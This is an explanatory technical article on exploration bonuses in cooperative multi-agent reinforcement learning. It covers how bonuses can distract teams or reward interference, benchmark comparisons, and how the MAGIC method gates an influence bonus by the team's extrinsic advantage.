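# Gating exploration bonuses by task advantage in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

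## What is an exploration bonus, and how does a team learn from one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to favour the actions that earned more. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning extends this to several agents that share one reward. An exploration bonus, or intrinsic reward, is extra reward that the training algorithm computes, typically because an agent reached an unfamiliar situation or changed what its teammates did. It encourages agents to try behaviour that has not yet earned any reward from the task. A bonus can also draw a team away from its task, so some designers add a gate, which is a rule that shrinks or blocks the bonus when the task is going badly.

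### The cooperative task

Researchers usually formalise the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) also uses this setting. At each time step the world is in some state s, and each agent chooses an action based only on its own observation of that state, which might cover just the area within a certain radius. The agents' actions together form a joint action, which sets the probabilities of the next state and produces a single number, the extrinsic reward. Every agent receives this same reward, which makes the task cooperative but also makes learning harder, because the agents cannot tell from the reward whose action earned it.

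An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions: given an observation, it assigns a probability to each action. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives twenty steps from now counts for about 3.6. The goal of training is to find the policies with the highest expected return.

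Most of the methods in this field also train a critic, a function V(s) that estimates the return to expect from state s onwards. The critic makes it possible to judge a single step without waiting for the episode to end. The one-step advantage compares what the critic expected before the step with what the step delivered:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the state that follows. Suppose several predators are chasing a prey and the critic values the current state at 10. The next step earns no reward, but two predators cut off an escape route, and the critic values the new state at 12. With γ = 0.95, the advantage is 0 + 11.4 − 10 = +1.4. If the predators instead block each other and the critic values the new state at 9, the advantage is 0 + 8.55 − 10 = −1.45. The learning algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative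 advantage less likely. If both the reward and the critic count only extrinsic reward, the result is the extrinsic team advantage, which *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses as the basis for its gate.

### Training together, acting apart

In their survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out a weakness in each of two ways to train a team. If each agent learns alone and treats the others as part of the environment, that environment keeps changing as the others learn. If one learner chooses every agent's action, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with five actions each have 5⁸, or 390,625, joint actions.

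The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm may use the full state and the actions of all agents during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. As Iqbal and Sha note, most training happens in simulation, where sharing information is easy. This suits exploration bonuses well, because a bonus can use any information available in the simulator and can be removed once training ends.

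Bonuses and gates sit on top of an existing learning algorithm, the backbone. Three names recur:

- **MADDPG** (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) gives each agent its own critic, which takes in the observations and actions of the whole team. Each policy outputs one definite action instead of probabilities.
- **MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) updates the policies using advantages from a centralised critic, and limits how much each update can gain from moving a policy away from the version that collected the data. Its sibling IPPO does the same without a centralised critic.
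- **QMIX** learns a value for each agent's possible actions and combines these into a team value. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the constraint that makes this work: raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore pick its own best action and the team still gets the joint action that the combined value ranks highest.

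### Why sparse rewards call for exploration

A dense reward gives feedback at nearly every step, such as for each metre of progress towards a goal. A sparse reward arrives only at rare events, such as success at the end. Dense rewards are easier to learn from, but Iqbal and Sha observe that they are often hard to specify without steering agents into behaviour that is good locally but poor overall. Rewarding only success avoids that problem, but if random actions never reach the reward, the agent has nothing to learn from. The critic predicts zero everywhere, and every advantage is zero.

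A simple chain of states shows how quickly this problem grows with distance from the reward. The agent can step left or right, and the only large reward is at the right-hand end. If it starts at the left-hand end and flips a coin at each step, its chance of walking straight to the reward is one in 16 with five states and about one in a million with 21. The first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, another example from Hao and colleagues, poses the same problem: the player must climb down, fetch a key for 100 points, then find the way back to a door worth 300.

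Exploration is harder for teams because the rare event may require several agents to do the right things in the right order. Hao and colleagues describe two agents who must both get through a door that stays open only while one of them stands on a switch. There is one switch on each side. The first agent has to hold the door open from the near side while the second goes through and steps on the far switch, which lets the first follow. Neither agent can discover this sequence alone, and they earn no reward for completing only half of it.

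Agents can also waste effort by exploring the same places. If each agent receives a bonus for rooms that are new to it, two agents may each search both rooms, even though the team learned all it needed from the first search of each. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes this redundancy as a common result of computing bonuses separately for each agent.

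### The main kinds of bonus

The oldest idea is to count how many times an agent has visited each state. With a bonus of 1/N, where N is that count, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the tenth. Counting works poorly when the agent almost never sees the same state twice, as with camera images or continuous positions, so later methods estimate a "pseudo-count" from how similar the state is to earlier ones.

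An alternative is to base the bonus on prediction error. A neural network learns to predict what will follow an action, and the bonus is the size of its error. The bonus fades as situations become familiar and predictable. The known weakness is the "noisy TV" problem, in which a screen of random static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus for watching it. Because an observation can be hard to predict without teaching the agent anything, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) separates bonuses for unpredictable observations from bonuses for changes in belief.

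Random network distillation (RND) also uses a prediction error, but it predicts the output of another network rather than the future. One network has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. A second network is trained to reproduce those numbers. Its error, which serves as the bonus, is small for observations like the ones it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

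Successor distance measures novelty by travel time. Let p(y | x) be the share of its discounted future that an agent starting at x spends at y. The distance from x to y is

d(x, y) = log [ p(y | y) / p(y | x) ]

If an agent starting at y spends 20% of that future at y, and one starting at x spends 2% of it there, the distance is log 10, or about 2.3. The distance can differ by direction, which makes sense because dropping off a ledge is quicker than climbing back up. Two related papers from Seoul National University base their bonus on this distance: *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026), whose method is called EFXplorer, and *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Yoon and Kim, 2026). In both, an agent's bonus at each step is the smallest distance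 to its current state from any state it visited earlier in the episode. An agent pacing around one spot therefore gets a small bonus, even if each position differs slightly from the last. Both methods learn the distance separately for each agent, from features such as its own position, because the space of whole-team states is too large.

The last kind, the influence bonus, exists only in teams and rewards an agent for affecting its teammates. An early form, social influence, rewards actions that most change what teammates do. Yu and colleagues instead measure the effect on where teammates end up. A learned model of the environment predicts the next few steps, once with the action the agent took and once with substitutes, and the bonus grows with the difference between the predictions. This can detect when a predator steps aside and a teammate therefore reaches a better position three steps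 later, an effect that comparing only the next state would miss.

Novelty bonuses can also take the whole team into account. Iqbal and Sha tried several ways of combining the agents' novelty estimates. One gives an agent a bonus equal to the lowest novelty that any team member assigns to its observation, so no agent gets much for exploring a region that a teammate already knows well. Another rewards an agent for continuing to explore regions it knows better than the average teammate does, in the hope that it will find something beyond them.

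### Adding the bonus to the task reward

The standard recipe is a sum. For agent i,

r_i = r_ext + β · r_int,i

where r_ext is the shared task reward, r_int,i is that agent's intrinsic reward and β is the bonus weight. Oh and colleagues call this the dominant framework for exploration in cooperative teams, partly because it works with almost any backbone; *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the same formula for a single agent. The agents no longer receive identical rewards, since each has its own bonus.

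An exploration bonus can affect learning by raising the advantage of the actions that earn it. Suppose the task reward is sparse and the critic still predicts zero everywhere. If a step to a new place earns an intrinsic reward of 20 and β = 0.1, the bonus adds 2 to the reward. The advantage rises from 0 to 2, and the action becomes more likely. This encourages the agent to leave familiar places, so it may eventually find the task reward. If the critic's estimates stayed the same, the same bonus would also raise the advantage of the predators who blocked each other from −1.45 to +0.55, reinforcing their mistake.

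Oh and colleagues argue that no fixed value of β suits every task, because tasks with dense rewards need only a small bonus, while tasks with sparse rewards need a much larger one. They add that a value that helps early in training can distract the team once it is close to a good policy. The bonus does not count towards the final score, which is the trained team's extrinsic return or the share of games it wins.

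### The test environments

Nearly all the evidence on gated bonuses comes from a handful of simulators. The simplest are the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE), flat worlds in which the agents are small moving discs. Yu and colleagues use three MPE tasks with five learning agents and episodes of 25 steps: predator-prey, cooperative navigation (the agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding) and a task that mixes cooperation with competition. Son and colleagues use a pursuit task called MPE-tag and a corridor task of their own, in which two groups of four agents must swap ends through a gap that fits at most two at a time. They also use VMAS, which simulates physical teamwork. In one VMAS task, four agents push a package too heavy for one.

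The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small battles from the video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) leaves out the game's economic side and keeps only the control of units in combat. Each unit is a separate agent with a limited field of view. Map names describe the armies, so 5m_vs_6m means five marines against six. SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions so that a team can't memorise one opening. SMAX, which *JaxMARL* (2023) introduced, is a faster imitation that runs without the StarCraft game engine. SMAC also has a map called "corridor", which is unrelated to the MPE corridor task. On this map, six zealots must block a narrow passage to survive twenty-four zerglings (*SMACv2*, 2022).

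MABrax divides a simulated robot among several agents. In one task, four agents each control one leg of a four-legged "ant". In another, six agents each control one joint of a running "half-cheetah".

Most of these tasks give frequent rewards by default. The table draws on the descriptions by Son and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues. For SMAC, it draws on *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022).

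| Task | Learning agents | What earns or costs reward | Frequent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey (MPE) | 5 | Catching prey | No |
| MPE-tag | 6 predators | +10 for a catch; each step costs the smallest predator–prey distance | Yes |
| MPE-corridor | 8 | Progress towards the goal; −1.5 for a collision; +0.5 per step at the goal; +2 when all eight arrive | Yes |
| VMAS transport | 4 | Each reduction in the package's distance from its goal | Yes |
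| SMAC | One per unit | Damage to enemies; +10 per kill; +200 for winning | Yes |
| MABrax | 4 or 6 | Moving forward | Yes |

A team may still need to explore even when reward is frequent. In MPE-corridor, agents earn reward at every step for heading straight to the goal, until all eight jam the entrance and some have to back off before any can get through. SMAC's rewards are dense because, as *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports, learning from wins and losses alone is prohibitively hard on most maps. Researchers who want a sparse version have to make one. For example, *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) rewards the team only when every enemy is dead. A good result on standard SMAC is therefore weak evidence that a bonus can help a team find a reward it has never seen.

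## How can an exploration bonus make a team perform worse?

Agents with an exploration bonus train on r_ext + β · r_int, but researchers evaluate the trained team on r_ext alone. The bonus does no lasting harm if the policy with the highest combined return also earns the highest task return, but this isn't guaranteed. In a team, a bonus can also disrupt learning long before the agents settle on a policy.

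### The best policy for the sum can be a poor one for the task

Suppose four agents must push a heavy package to a goal. They can settle on one of three plans: deliver it directly, push it along a winding route and deliver it late, or abandon it and roam the map. The table gives made-up, undiscounted returns for one agent.

| Plan | Task return | Intrinsic return | Sum at β = 0.05 | Sum at β = 0.15 | Sum at β = 0.3 |
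|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver directly | 10 | 20 | **11** | 13 | 16 |
| Take the winding route | 7 | 50 | 9.5 | **14.5** | 22 |
| Roam | 0 | 90 | 4.5 | 13.5 | **27** |

Direct delivery has the highest sum at the lowest weight, the winding route at the middle weight, and roaming at the highest weight. A worse plan has a higher sum than a better one when β exceeds its loss in task return divided by its gain in bonus. The winding route has a task return 3 lower than direct delivery and a bonus 30 higher, so its sum is higher once β exceeds 0.1. A better learning algorithm would not help, because at β = 0.3 it would only find the roaming plan more reliably.

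There is a limit to the damage. Let E(π) be the task return of a policy π and I(π) its intrinsic return. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π_β the best policy for the sum. Since π_β has the highest sum,

E(π*) + βI(π*) ≤ E(π_β) + βI(π_β)

and therefore

E(π*) − E(π_β) ≤ β [I(π_β) − I(π*)]

The team loses at most β times as much task return as the extra bonus it collects, where β is the bonus's weight. This loss stays small if β is small or if the bonus shrinks to nothing as the world becomes familiar. But some bonuses don't have to shrink during training. A bonus for influencing teammates can be as large in the last week as in the first, and a bonus that compares each state only with earlier states in the same episode resets every episode.

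### How much weight is too much?

Oh and colleagues varied the weight of the exploration bonus on SMAX-27m, a battle in which 27 marines face 30. MAPPO reached a mean return of 0.430 without a bonus and 0.449 with a fixed weight of 0.1. The return dropped at weights above 0.15. At a weight of 0.3 it was below 0.2, less than half its value at 0.1, and at 0.5 it was close to zero. The graph labels the weights as the floor of the paper's adaptive schedule, so the true weights may have been somewhat higher, but raising the weight too far clearly reduced the return.

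An exploration bonus can also be too small. On MPE-corridor, Son and colleagues compared fixed weights of 0.02, 0.1 and 1, and only 0.1 worked well.

These numbers don't carry over from one task to another, because the effect of β depends on the size of both rewards. Oh and colleagues list intrinsic reward scales of 2.0 for MPE, 1.0 for MABrax and 0.01 for SMAX, so a weight of 0.3 has quite a different effect in each of these families of tasks.

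### Distraction by cheap novelty

An exploration bonus can do harm most simply by rewarding novelty that is easy to find but useless. MPE-tag has plenty of such novelty. At each step, the team receives a penalty equal to the distance between the prey and the *nearest* predator, so as long as one predator stays close, the other five can explore the empty corners without increasing the penalty. The team makes fewer catches, but at most steps the task reward gives those five no reason to return.

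The best evidence of distraction comes from single-agent experiments on Atari games, where teammates cannot be the cause. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) added several bonuses to the Rainbow learning algorithm and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration, which uses no bonus and occasionally takes a random action. The bonuses helped greatly on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But on a set of five mostly easy games, a pseudo-count bonus did worse than ε-greedy on four of them, and bonuses based on prediction error only matched ε-greedy.

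In the fuller study, *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) covered 60 games. Apart from *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonuses improved performance on some games and worsened it on others by about the same amount. Bonuses are usually tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and those settings might not suit other games, so the researchers retuned two of the bonuses on five easier games. They still found little benefit elsewhere. Training on hard games for a billion frames instead of 200 million did not help either.

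The authors suggest that a bonus can hurt by "skewing the reward landscape". In their comparisons, NoisyNets, which explores by adding randomness to the neural network's weights and leaves the reward unchanged, did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge* but gave the most consistent improvements across the other games. This fits the idea that altering the objective hurts performance, though NoisyNets also explores differently from the bonus methods.

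### Randomness mistaken for novelty

The noisy-TV problem arises because prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* separates epistemic uncertainty, which more experience would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which experience cannot remove.

In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent rewarded only for its prediction error explores a grid in which one half behaves predictably and the other half is random. Early in training, it spends 11.2% of its visits in the predictable half. By step 15,000 this share has fallen to almost zero, and it stays there. Random network distillation fails in the same way if its input includes the random pixels, because every visit to a noisy cell produces an input that looks new.

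Some versions of curiosity try to ignore anything the agent cannot affect, but this does not help when the agent controls the distraction. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) considers a screen that changes to a random image whenever the agent takes a particular action. The policy with the highest combined return then keeps taking that action to change the image, so the objective is biased, as in the package example. An endless sequence of new images could also trap an agent without being random, even if its bonus ignored random switching between a few familiar images.

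Teammates can distract a curious agent in the same way as the television. They often choose actions at random, especially early in training, their policies keep changing, and they act on observations that the curious agent may not share. An agent with a bonus for surprise can therefore collect it by staying near a teammate that behaves erratically. In a related result, Son and colleagues found that performance dropped when they computed novelty from an agent's whole observation, which includes its teammates, instead of only its own state. They attribute the drop to unstable novelty estimates caused by the teammates' changing behaviour.

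Ignoring teammates altogether would throw away useful information, since a teammate's unexpected move may reveal something about the task. Pan, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Wonder Wins Ways*, propose a module called CERMIC that tries to keep the useful surprises and filter out the rest. It works without communication between agents:

1. A network compresses the agent's state and action into a short code. Training favours codes that help to predict the next state and penalises unnecessary detail.
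2. The module builds a graph of the other agents it has detected, with a predicted state for each and their relative positions. This graph adjusts how strictly the first network compresses.
3. The graph counts for more when the intentions it infers fit the previous ones and the latest task reward. Early in training the fit is poor, so unreliable guesses about teammates have little effect.
4. The bonus measures how much a new experience would change the module's own parameters. Random static should earn little once the module has nothing left to learn from it.

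Pan and colleagues report that CERMIC outperforms earlier methods on sparse-reward versions of VMAS, SMACv2 and Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. CERMIC improves what the bonus measures but still adds it directly to the task reward, so even the improved bonus can compete with the task.

### Influence that gets in a teammate's way

Influence bonuses have a different weakness, which is that they measure the size of an effect and ignore whether it helped. The formula from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes this easy to see. Agent k receives

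c_k = Σ_j D_KL [ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

The first distribution gives the probabilities of teammate j's actions, given the action agent k took. The second averages those probabilities over every action k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

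Suppose agent k can clear a passage or block it. Its teammate advances with probability 0.9 if the passage is clear and 0.1 if it is blocked. If k does each half the time, the teammate's average probability of advancing is 0.5, and clearing and blocking both earn a bonus of 0.37. Now suppose k learns to help and clears the passage 80% of the time. The average rises to 0.74. Clearing now earns only 0.08, because the teammate was probably going to advance anyway, while blocking earns 0.92. The bonus for blocking therefore grows as the team cooperates better.

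Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, but the influence bonus helped in their own experiments. They used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which agents gather apples and each agent has its own reward. Agents with the bonus reached a higher collective reward than ordinary agents in both games, and in Harvest the ordinary agents barely learned. In one Cleanup run, the influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a teammate could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside the teammate's own view. The researchers raised the weight of the bonus gradually and reported the best settings they found, so the results show that influence can help when the bonus is weighted well.

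Another version of the influence bonus rewards agents only for influence through messages. Agents trained on task reward can ignore a useless message, so a sender should gain influence only by providing useful information. This safeguard does not extend to physical influence, which teammates can't always ignore. On MPE-corridor, for example, an influence bonus could reward an agent for stopping in the passage, because teammates waiting to get through would have to react.

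### Exploration that unsettles everyone else

When one agent explores, it changes the environment in which its teammates learn. In the door and switch example, suppose that holding the switch brings a task return of 10 if the teammate goes through the door and 0 if it wanders off, while another job that needs no help brings 4. If the teammate goes through 90% of the time, holding the switch is worth 9 on average. If a bonus tempts the teammate away and it goes through only 30% of the time, holding the switch is worth 3, and the agent on the switch learns to take the other job. The explorer then gains nothing by coming back to the door, even if its bonus has faded. Son and colleagues describe this kind of collapse, in which a temporary drop in reward pushes teammates towards safer individual behaviour and they stop coordinating.

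The bonus can also draw the agent on the switch away from it, because standing still reveals nothing new. If the other job brings a task reward of 4 and a weighted bonus of 6, its total of 10 beats the 9 from holding the switch for an almost perfectly reliable partner. With a shared reward alone, an agent never gains by lowering the team's reward, but with individual bonuses it can.

Large teams are more exposed to disruption from exploring teammates. If each agent independently spends 5% of its steps exploring, no agent is exploring at about 66% of steps in a team of eight, compared with about 25% in a team of 27. In the larger team, each agent therefore usually learns alongside at least one teammate that is exploring.

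### Who earned the bonus?

Giving every agent the same bonus would restore their common interest, but it would again be hard to tell whose action earned the reward. If one of five agents finds a new room and all five receive a bonus of 10, the algorithm also reinforces whatever the other four were doing, even if they were stuck against a wall. These errors average out over many episodes, but they slow learning.

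In *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives*, Delos Reyes, Son and colleagues (2022) write that curiosity about an agent's own observations leads to uncoordinated exploration, while curiosity about the team's joint observation gives agents little idea of what each contributed. As a compromise, they add the prediction errors for the two kinds of observation, and they report that this worked better than the alternatives in sparse-reward navigation tasks.

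Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learned bonus also causes difficulty because it keeps changing. Suppose the critic's estimate includes a weighted bonus of 2 for entering a room, but the room is now familiar and the bonus is only 0.5. Until the estimate adjusts, the advantage of entering is 1.5 too low, although the room is still just as useful for the task. With a shared bonus, the algorithm has to divide credit among the agents for a reward that keeps changing.

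Li and colleagues instead give each agent a bonus for its own contribution. A model predicts the next state with and without that agent's action as input, and the bonus is the difference between the two predictions. This leaves out the effects of teammates and of chance. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* similarly compares the likelihood of an agent's actual observation with that of a hypothetical alternative. Both methods make credit clearer, but a large contribution can still be harmful. It therefore matters that Li and colleagues train the final policy on task reward alone and use the bonus only for a separate exploration policy.

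### How often do exploration methods hurt in practice?

Oh and colleagues compared several methods on seven tasks, with ten training runs each. COIN rewards agents for counterfactual influence and keeps separate policies for exploring and for doing the task. MAVEN gives all agents a shared random variable so the team tries different joint behaviours. The backbone is MAPPO for the MPE and SMAX tasks and IPPO for the rest.

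| Task | Backbone alone | Fixed bonus, β = 0.1 | COIN | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE-corridor | −1477 | −259 | −2729 | −1584 |
| MPE-tag | 3622 | 3542 | 216 | 2329 |
| SMAX-3s5z | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.193 | 0.450 |
| SMAX-27m | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| Ant | 1659 | 2509 | 2724 | 2282 |
| Ant carrying a ball | 830 | 1540 | 1702 | 1498 |
| Half-cheetah | 2720 | 2746 | 1678 | 2398 |

COIN falls far below the backbone on both MPE tasks and both SMAX tasks but beats it by a wide margin on the two ant tasks. Reward frequency does not explain the split, since the half-cheetah also earns reward for moving forward and COIN does badly there. MAVEN follows a similar pattern with smaller losses. The plain fixed bonus does much better than either on the MPE and SMAX tasks. It falls below the backbone only on MPE-tag, and that gap is well within the variation between runs. A bonus with a sensible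 weight therefore does not necessarily hurt performance.

The table cannot show which mechanism caused COIN's losses, and it comes from researchers promoting a rival method. They chose each method's settings from two or three candidates using a single training run, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent test in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They ran eleven existing algorithms on fully cooperative tasks. Four of the algorithms are exploration methods: EOI, which encourages individuality; EMC, which uses curiosity; MASER, which generates subgoals; and CDS, which encourages diversity while agents share experience. Each of the four builds on a standard algorithm, its backbone, which is also in the benchmark, so the two scores can be compared. Higher is better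 in every row.

| Task | MAA2C → EOI | QPLEX → EMC | QPLEX → CDS | QMIX → MASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8 grid, 3 agents | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.63 → 0.00 | 0.63 → 0.00 | 0.94 → 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 4 agents | 6.87 → 12.09 | 11.73 → 0.00 | 11.73 → 27.37 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Covering landmarks, 5 agents | −2313 → −5817 | −1801 → −1962 | −1801 → −1642 | −2531 → −1940 |
| Pressure plates, 4 agents | −282 → −3051 | −652 → −4518 | −652 → −1926 | −211 → −88 |

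The foraging result is striking because the task has sparse rewards, where exploration methods should be most useful. Agents must find food and then collect it together. All three backbones make progress, but all four exploration methods score zero. Results on other tasks are mixed, and some scores vary widely across the five training runs. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that EOI, EMC and MASER mostly underperform standard algorithms, with CDS as the exception.

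EOI's emphasis on individuality may get in the way of close coordination. EMC and MASER use the algorithm's value estimates to guide exploration. When agents almost never receive a reward, those estimates are poor and steer the team towards irrelevant goals.

The benchmark used the settings that each method's creators recommended for difficult tasks, without extensive tuning, partly because preliminary runs showed no significant differences. The useful range of weights was narrow on SMAX-27m, so some of these losses may still come from bonuses that were the wrong size for the new tasks.

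## How does a gate based on task advantage work?

To keep an influence bonus from rewarding harmful interference, Yu and colleagues multiply it by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the task is going. In their method, MAGIC, agent i learns from the reward

r_i = r_ext + β · κ · c_i

Here c_i is agent i's score for how much its action changed its teammates' futures, and κ is the gate, which the whole team shares. The gate is near 1 when the team's latest step went much better for the task than the critic predicted, and near 0 when it went much worse.

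### SCIC, the ungated predecessor

*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influence bonus called SCIC. Agents can affect each other only in some situations, so SCIC rewards them for reaching those situations. For example, a robot can change where another robot goes next if it is right in front of it, but not from the far side of the map.

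SCIC measures influence as the conditional mutual information between an agent's action and a teammate's next state. This is how much knowing the action would improve a prediction of where the teammate ends up, and it is zero if the action makes no difference. To estimate it, SCIC trains a model of how teammates move and draws actions uniformly at random, using 64 samples per estimate. It then sums the agent's influence over all its teammates, multiplies the total by a fixed weight and adds the result to the task reward. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.5 on a task with five predators, and 0.01 worked best.

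SCIC covers only the next step, so it misses effects that take longer to appear. It also measures what the agent *could* do in a situation rather than what it did, so an agent standing at the entrance to a passage earns the bonus whether it lets its teammate through or blocks the way.

### How MAGIC scores an action

MAGIC scores the action that the agent took. For each agent and each step of experience, the algorithm does the following:

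1. It keeps the current state and the other agents' actions fixed, and replaces this agent's action with K = 64 alternatives. In StarCraft it samples from the actions the game allows at that moment. In tasks with continuous actions it samples from the full range.
2. A learned model predicts what happens over the next H = 3 steps, once for the real action and once for each alternative. Only the first action differs. After that, every agent follows its current policy, so teammates can react.
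3. For each teammate, it compares the predicted future after the real action with the predicted future after each alternative. The comparison uses features such as position, speed and health, rescaled so that no feature dominates because of its units.
4. It averages these distances over the alternatives, the teammates and the three steps.
5. It divides the average by the running standard deviation of recent scores and caps the result at 5.

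In symbols, the average in step 4 is

c̃_i = (1/H) Σ_h (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (1/K) Σ_k ‖ z_j(ŝ_{t+h}) − z_j(ŝᵏ_{t+h}) ‖

where N is the number of agents, ŝ is the predicted state after the real action, ŝᵏ is the predicted state after alternative k, and z_j picks out the features of teammate j. The final score is c_i = min(c̃_i / σ_c, 5), where σ_c is the running standard deviation. (In an abstract on Microsoft's website, Yu and colleagues describe the score as conditional mutual information, as in SCIC, but the full paper uses these distances.)

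Suppose a predator steps aside. The average distance between its teammates' predicted futures is 0 after one step, 0.3 after two and 0.9 after three, as a teammate takes the newly opened route. The mean over the three steps is 0.4, and if σ_c is 0.2, dividing by it gives a score of 2. A version that used only the first step would give a score of 0.

Looking further ahead would catch slower effects, but the model's errors build up. Averaged over three SMAC maps, its prediction error after a replaced action was 0.013 at a horizon of one step, 0.039 at three and 0.345 at ten. At ten steps, its predictions no longer distinguished actions with large effects from actions with small ones.

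The method also requires a lot of computation. With five agents, the alternatives alone take 5 × 64 × 3 = 960 predictions for each step of experience. Yu and colleagues report that training takes about 10% longer than with SCIC and 37.5% longer than with plain MAPPO. The trained team runs at normal speed because it no longer uses the model, the score or the gate.

The score has a bias that the gate has to correct. Suppose an agent has five possible moves, four that leave a passage open and one that blocks it, and let the distance between an open and a blocked future be 1. If the agent blocks the passage, all four alternatives would have left it open, so the score before scaling is 1. If the agent leaves the passage open, only one of the four alternatives would have blocked it, so the score is 0.25. Like the social influence bonus, the score can therefore favour blocking, here because few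 of the available moves block the passage.

### From task advantage to gate

The gate starts with a critic, V_ext, that learns only from the task reward. In the experiments with MADDPG, this critic is a separate network. With MAPPO, it is an additional value output. From its estimates the algorithm computes the one-step extrinsic team advantage, A, which is positive when a step went better for the task than expected. It then compares this advantage with recent ones, using a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ:

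Ā = (A − μ) / σ

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Finally, a sigmoid function turns the normalised advantage into a number between 0 and 1:

κ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Ā/τ))

The temperature τ controls how sharply the gate reacts. Yu and colleagues set τ to 1 and the bonus weight β to 0.05. They use the same values of β, τ, K and H across all tasks in the main experiments.

### Why the gate's critic must not learn from the bonus

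The backbone trains its own critic on the combined reward, which its agents are learning to maximise. The gate needs a different critic, because otherwise the exploration bonus could itself cause the gate to open.

When the two predators from earlier block each other, the critic's estimate of the task return falls from 10 to 9, and the advantage is −1.45. Agents in a crowd affect each other strongly, so the crowded state might lead to 3 more in future bonuses than the previous state. If the critic had also learned to predict bonuses, its estimate would then rise from 10 to 12, and the advantage would be 0 + 0.95 × 12 − 10 = +1.4. The gate would open on a step that hurt the task, and the agents would receive larger bonuses for crowding together. The critic would then learn to assign even higher values to crowded states, which would open the gate further.

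Earlier work also kept separate estimates for the two rewards. *Adventurer* (2025), an exploration method for single agents, computes one advantage from the task reward and another from the bonus, then adds them with a weight. MAGIC goes further by using the task advantage to decide how much of the bonus to add.

Even a critic that never learns from the bonus is affected by it, because the bonus changes how the agents behave and V_ext estimates the task return of the team as it currently behaves. If the bonus gradually lowers a team's return from 10 to 5, the critic's estimates also fall. An ordinary step then counts as average again, and the gate is about half open, as it was before the decline. The gate can respond to a step that is worse than usual, but it doesn't compare the team's current performance with its earlier performance.

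### Three steps with the same score

Suppose the recent task advantages have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.2. An agent has a score of 2 on three different steps, so without a gate it would receive a bonus of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 each time.

| What happened | Task advantage | Normalised | Gate | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators cut off an escape route | +1.4 | +1 | 0.73 | 0.073 |
| An average step | +0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
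| The prey slips past them | −2.2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.012 |

The bonus on the worst step is about a sixth of the bonus on the best. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so a high enough score can make up for a small gate. In the passage example, blocking had a score four times as high as leaving the passage open. If blocking has a normalised advantage of −2 and leaving the passage open has +1, leaving it open gets the larger bonus. If the advantages are −1 and 0, blocking still gets about twice as large a bonus.

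The gate also never turns the bonus into a penalty, so any direct punishment for a harmful step has to come from the task reward. A reduced bonus can still discourage the step indirectly. Once the backbone's own critic has learned to predict a bonus of about 0.05 in a situation, a bonus of 0.012 falls 0.038 short, which slightly lowers the advantage of the action.

On an average step, agents receive half the ungated bonus. If outcomes are better and worse than expected about equally often and by about the same amount, the gate halves the total bonus over training. Removing the gate without changing β therefore stops the bonus from depending on the task and also roughly doubles it. Halving β in the ungated version would isolate the first effect.

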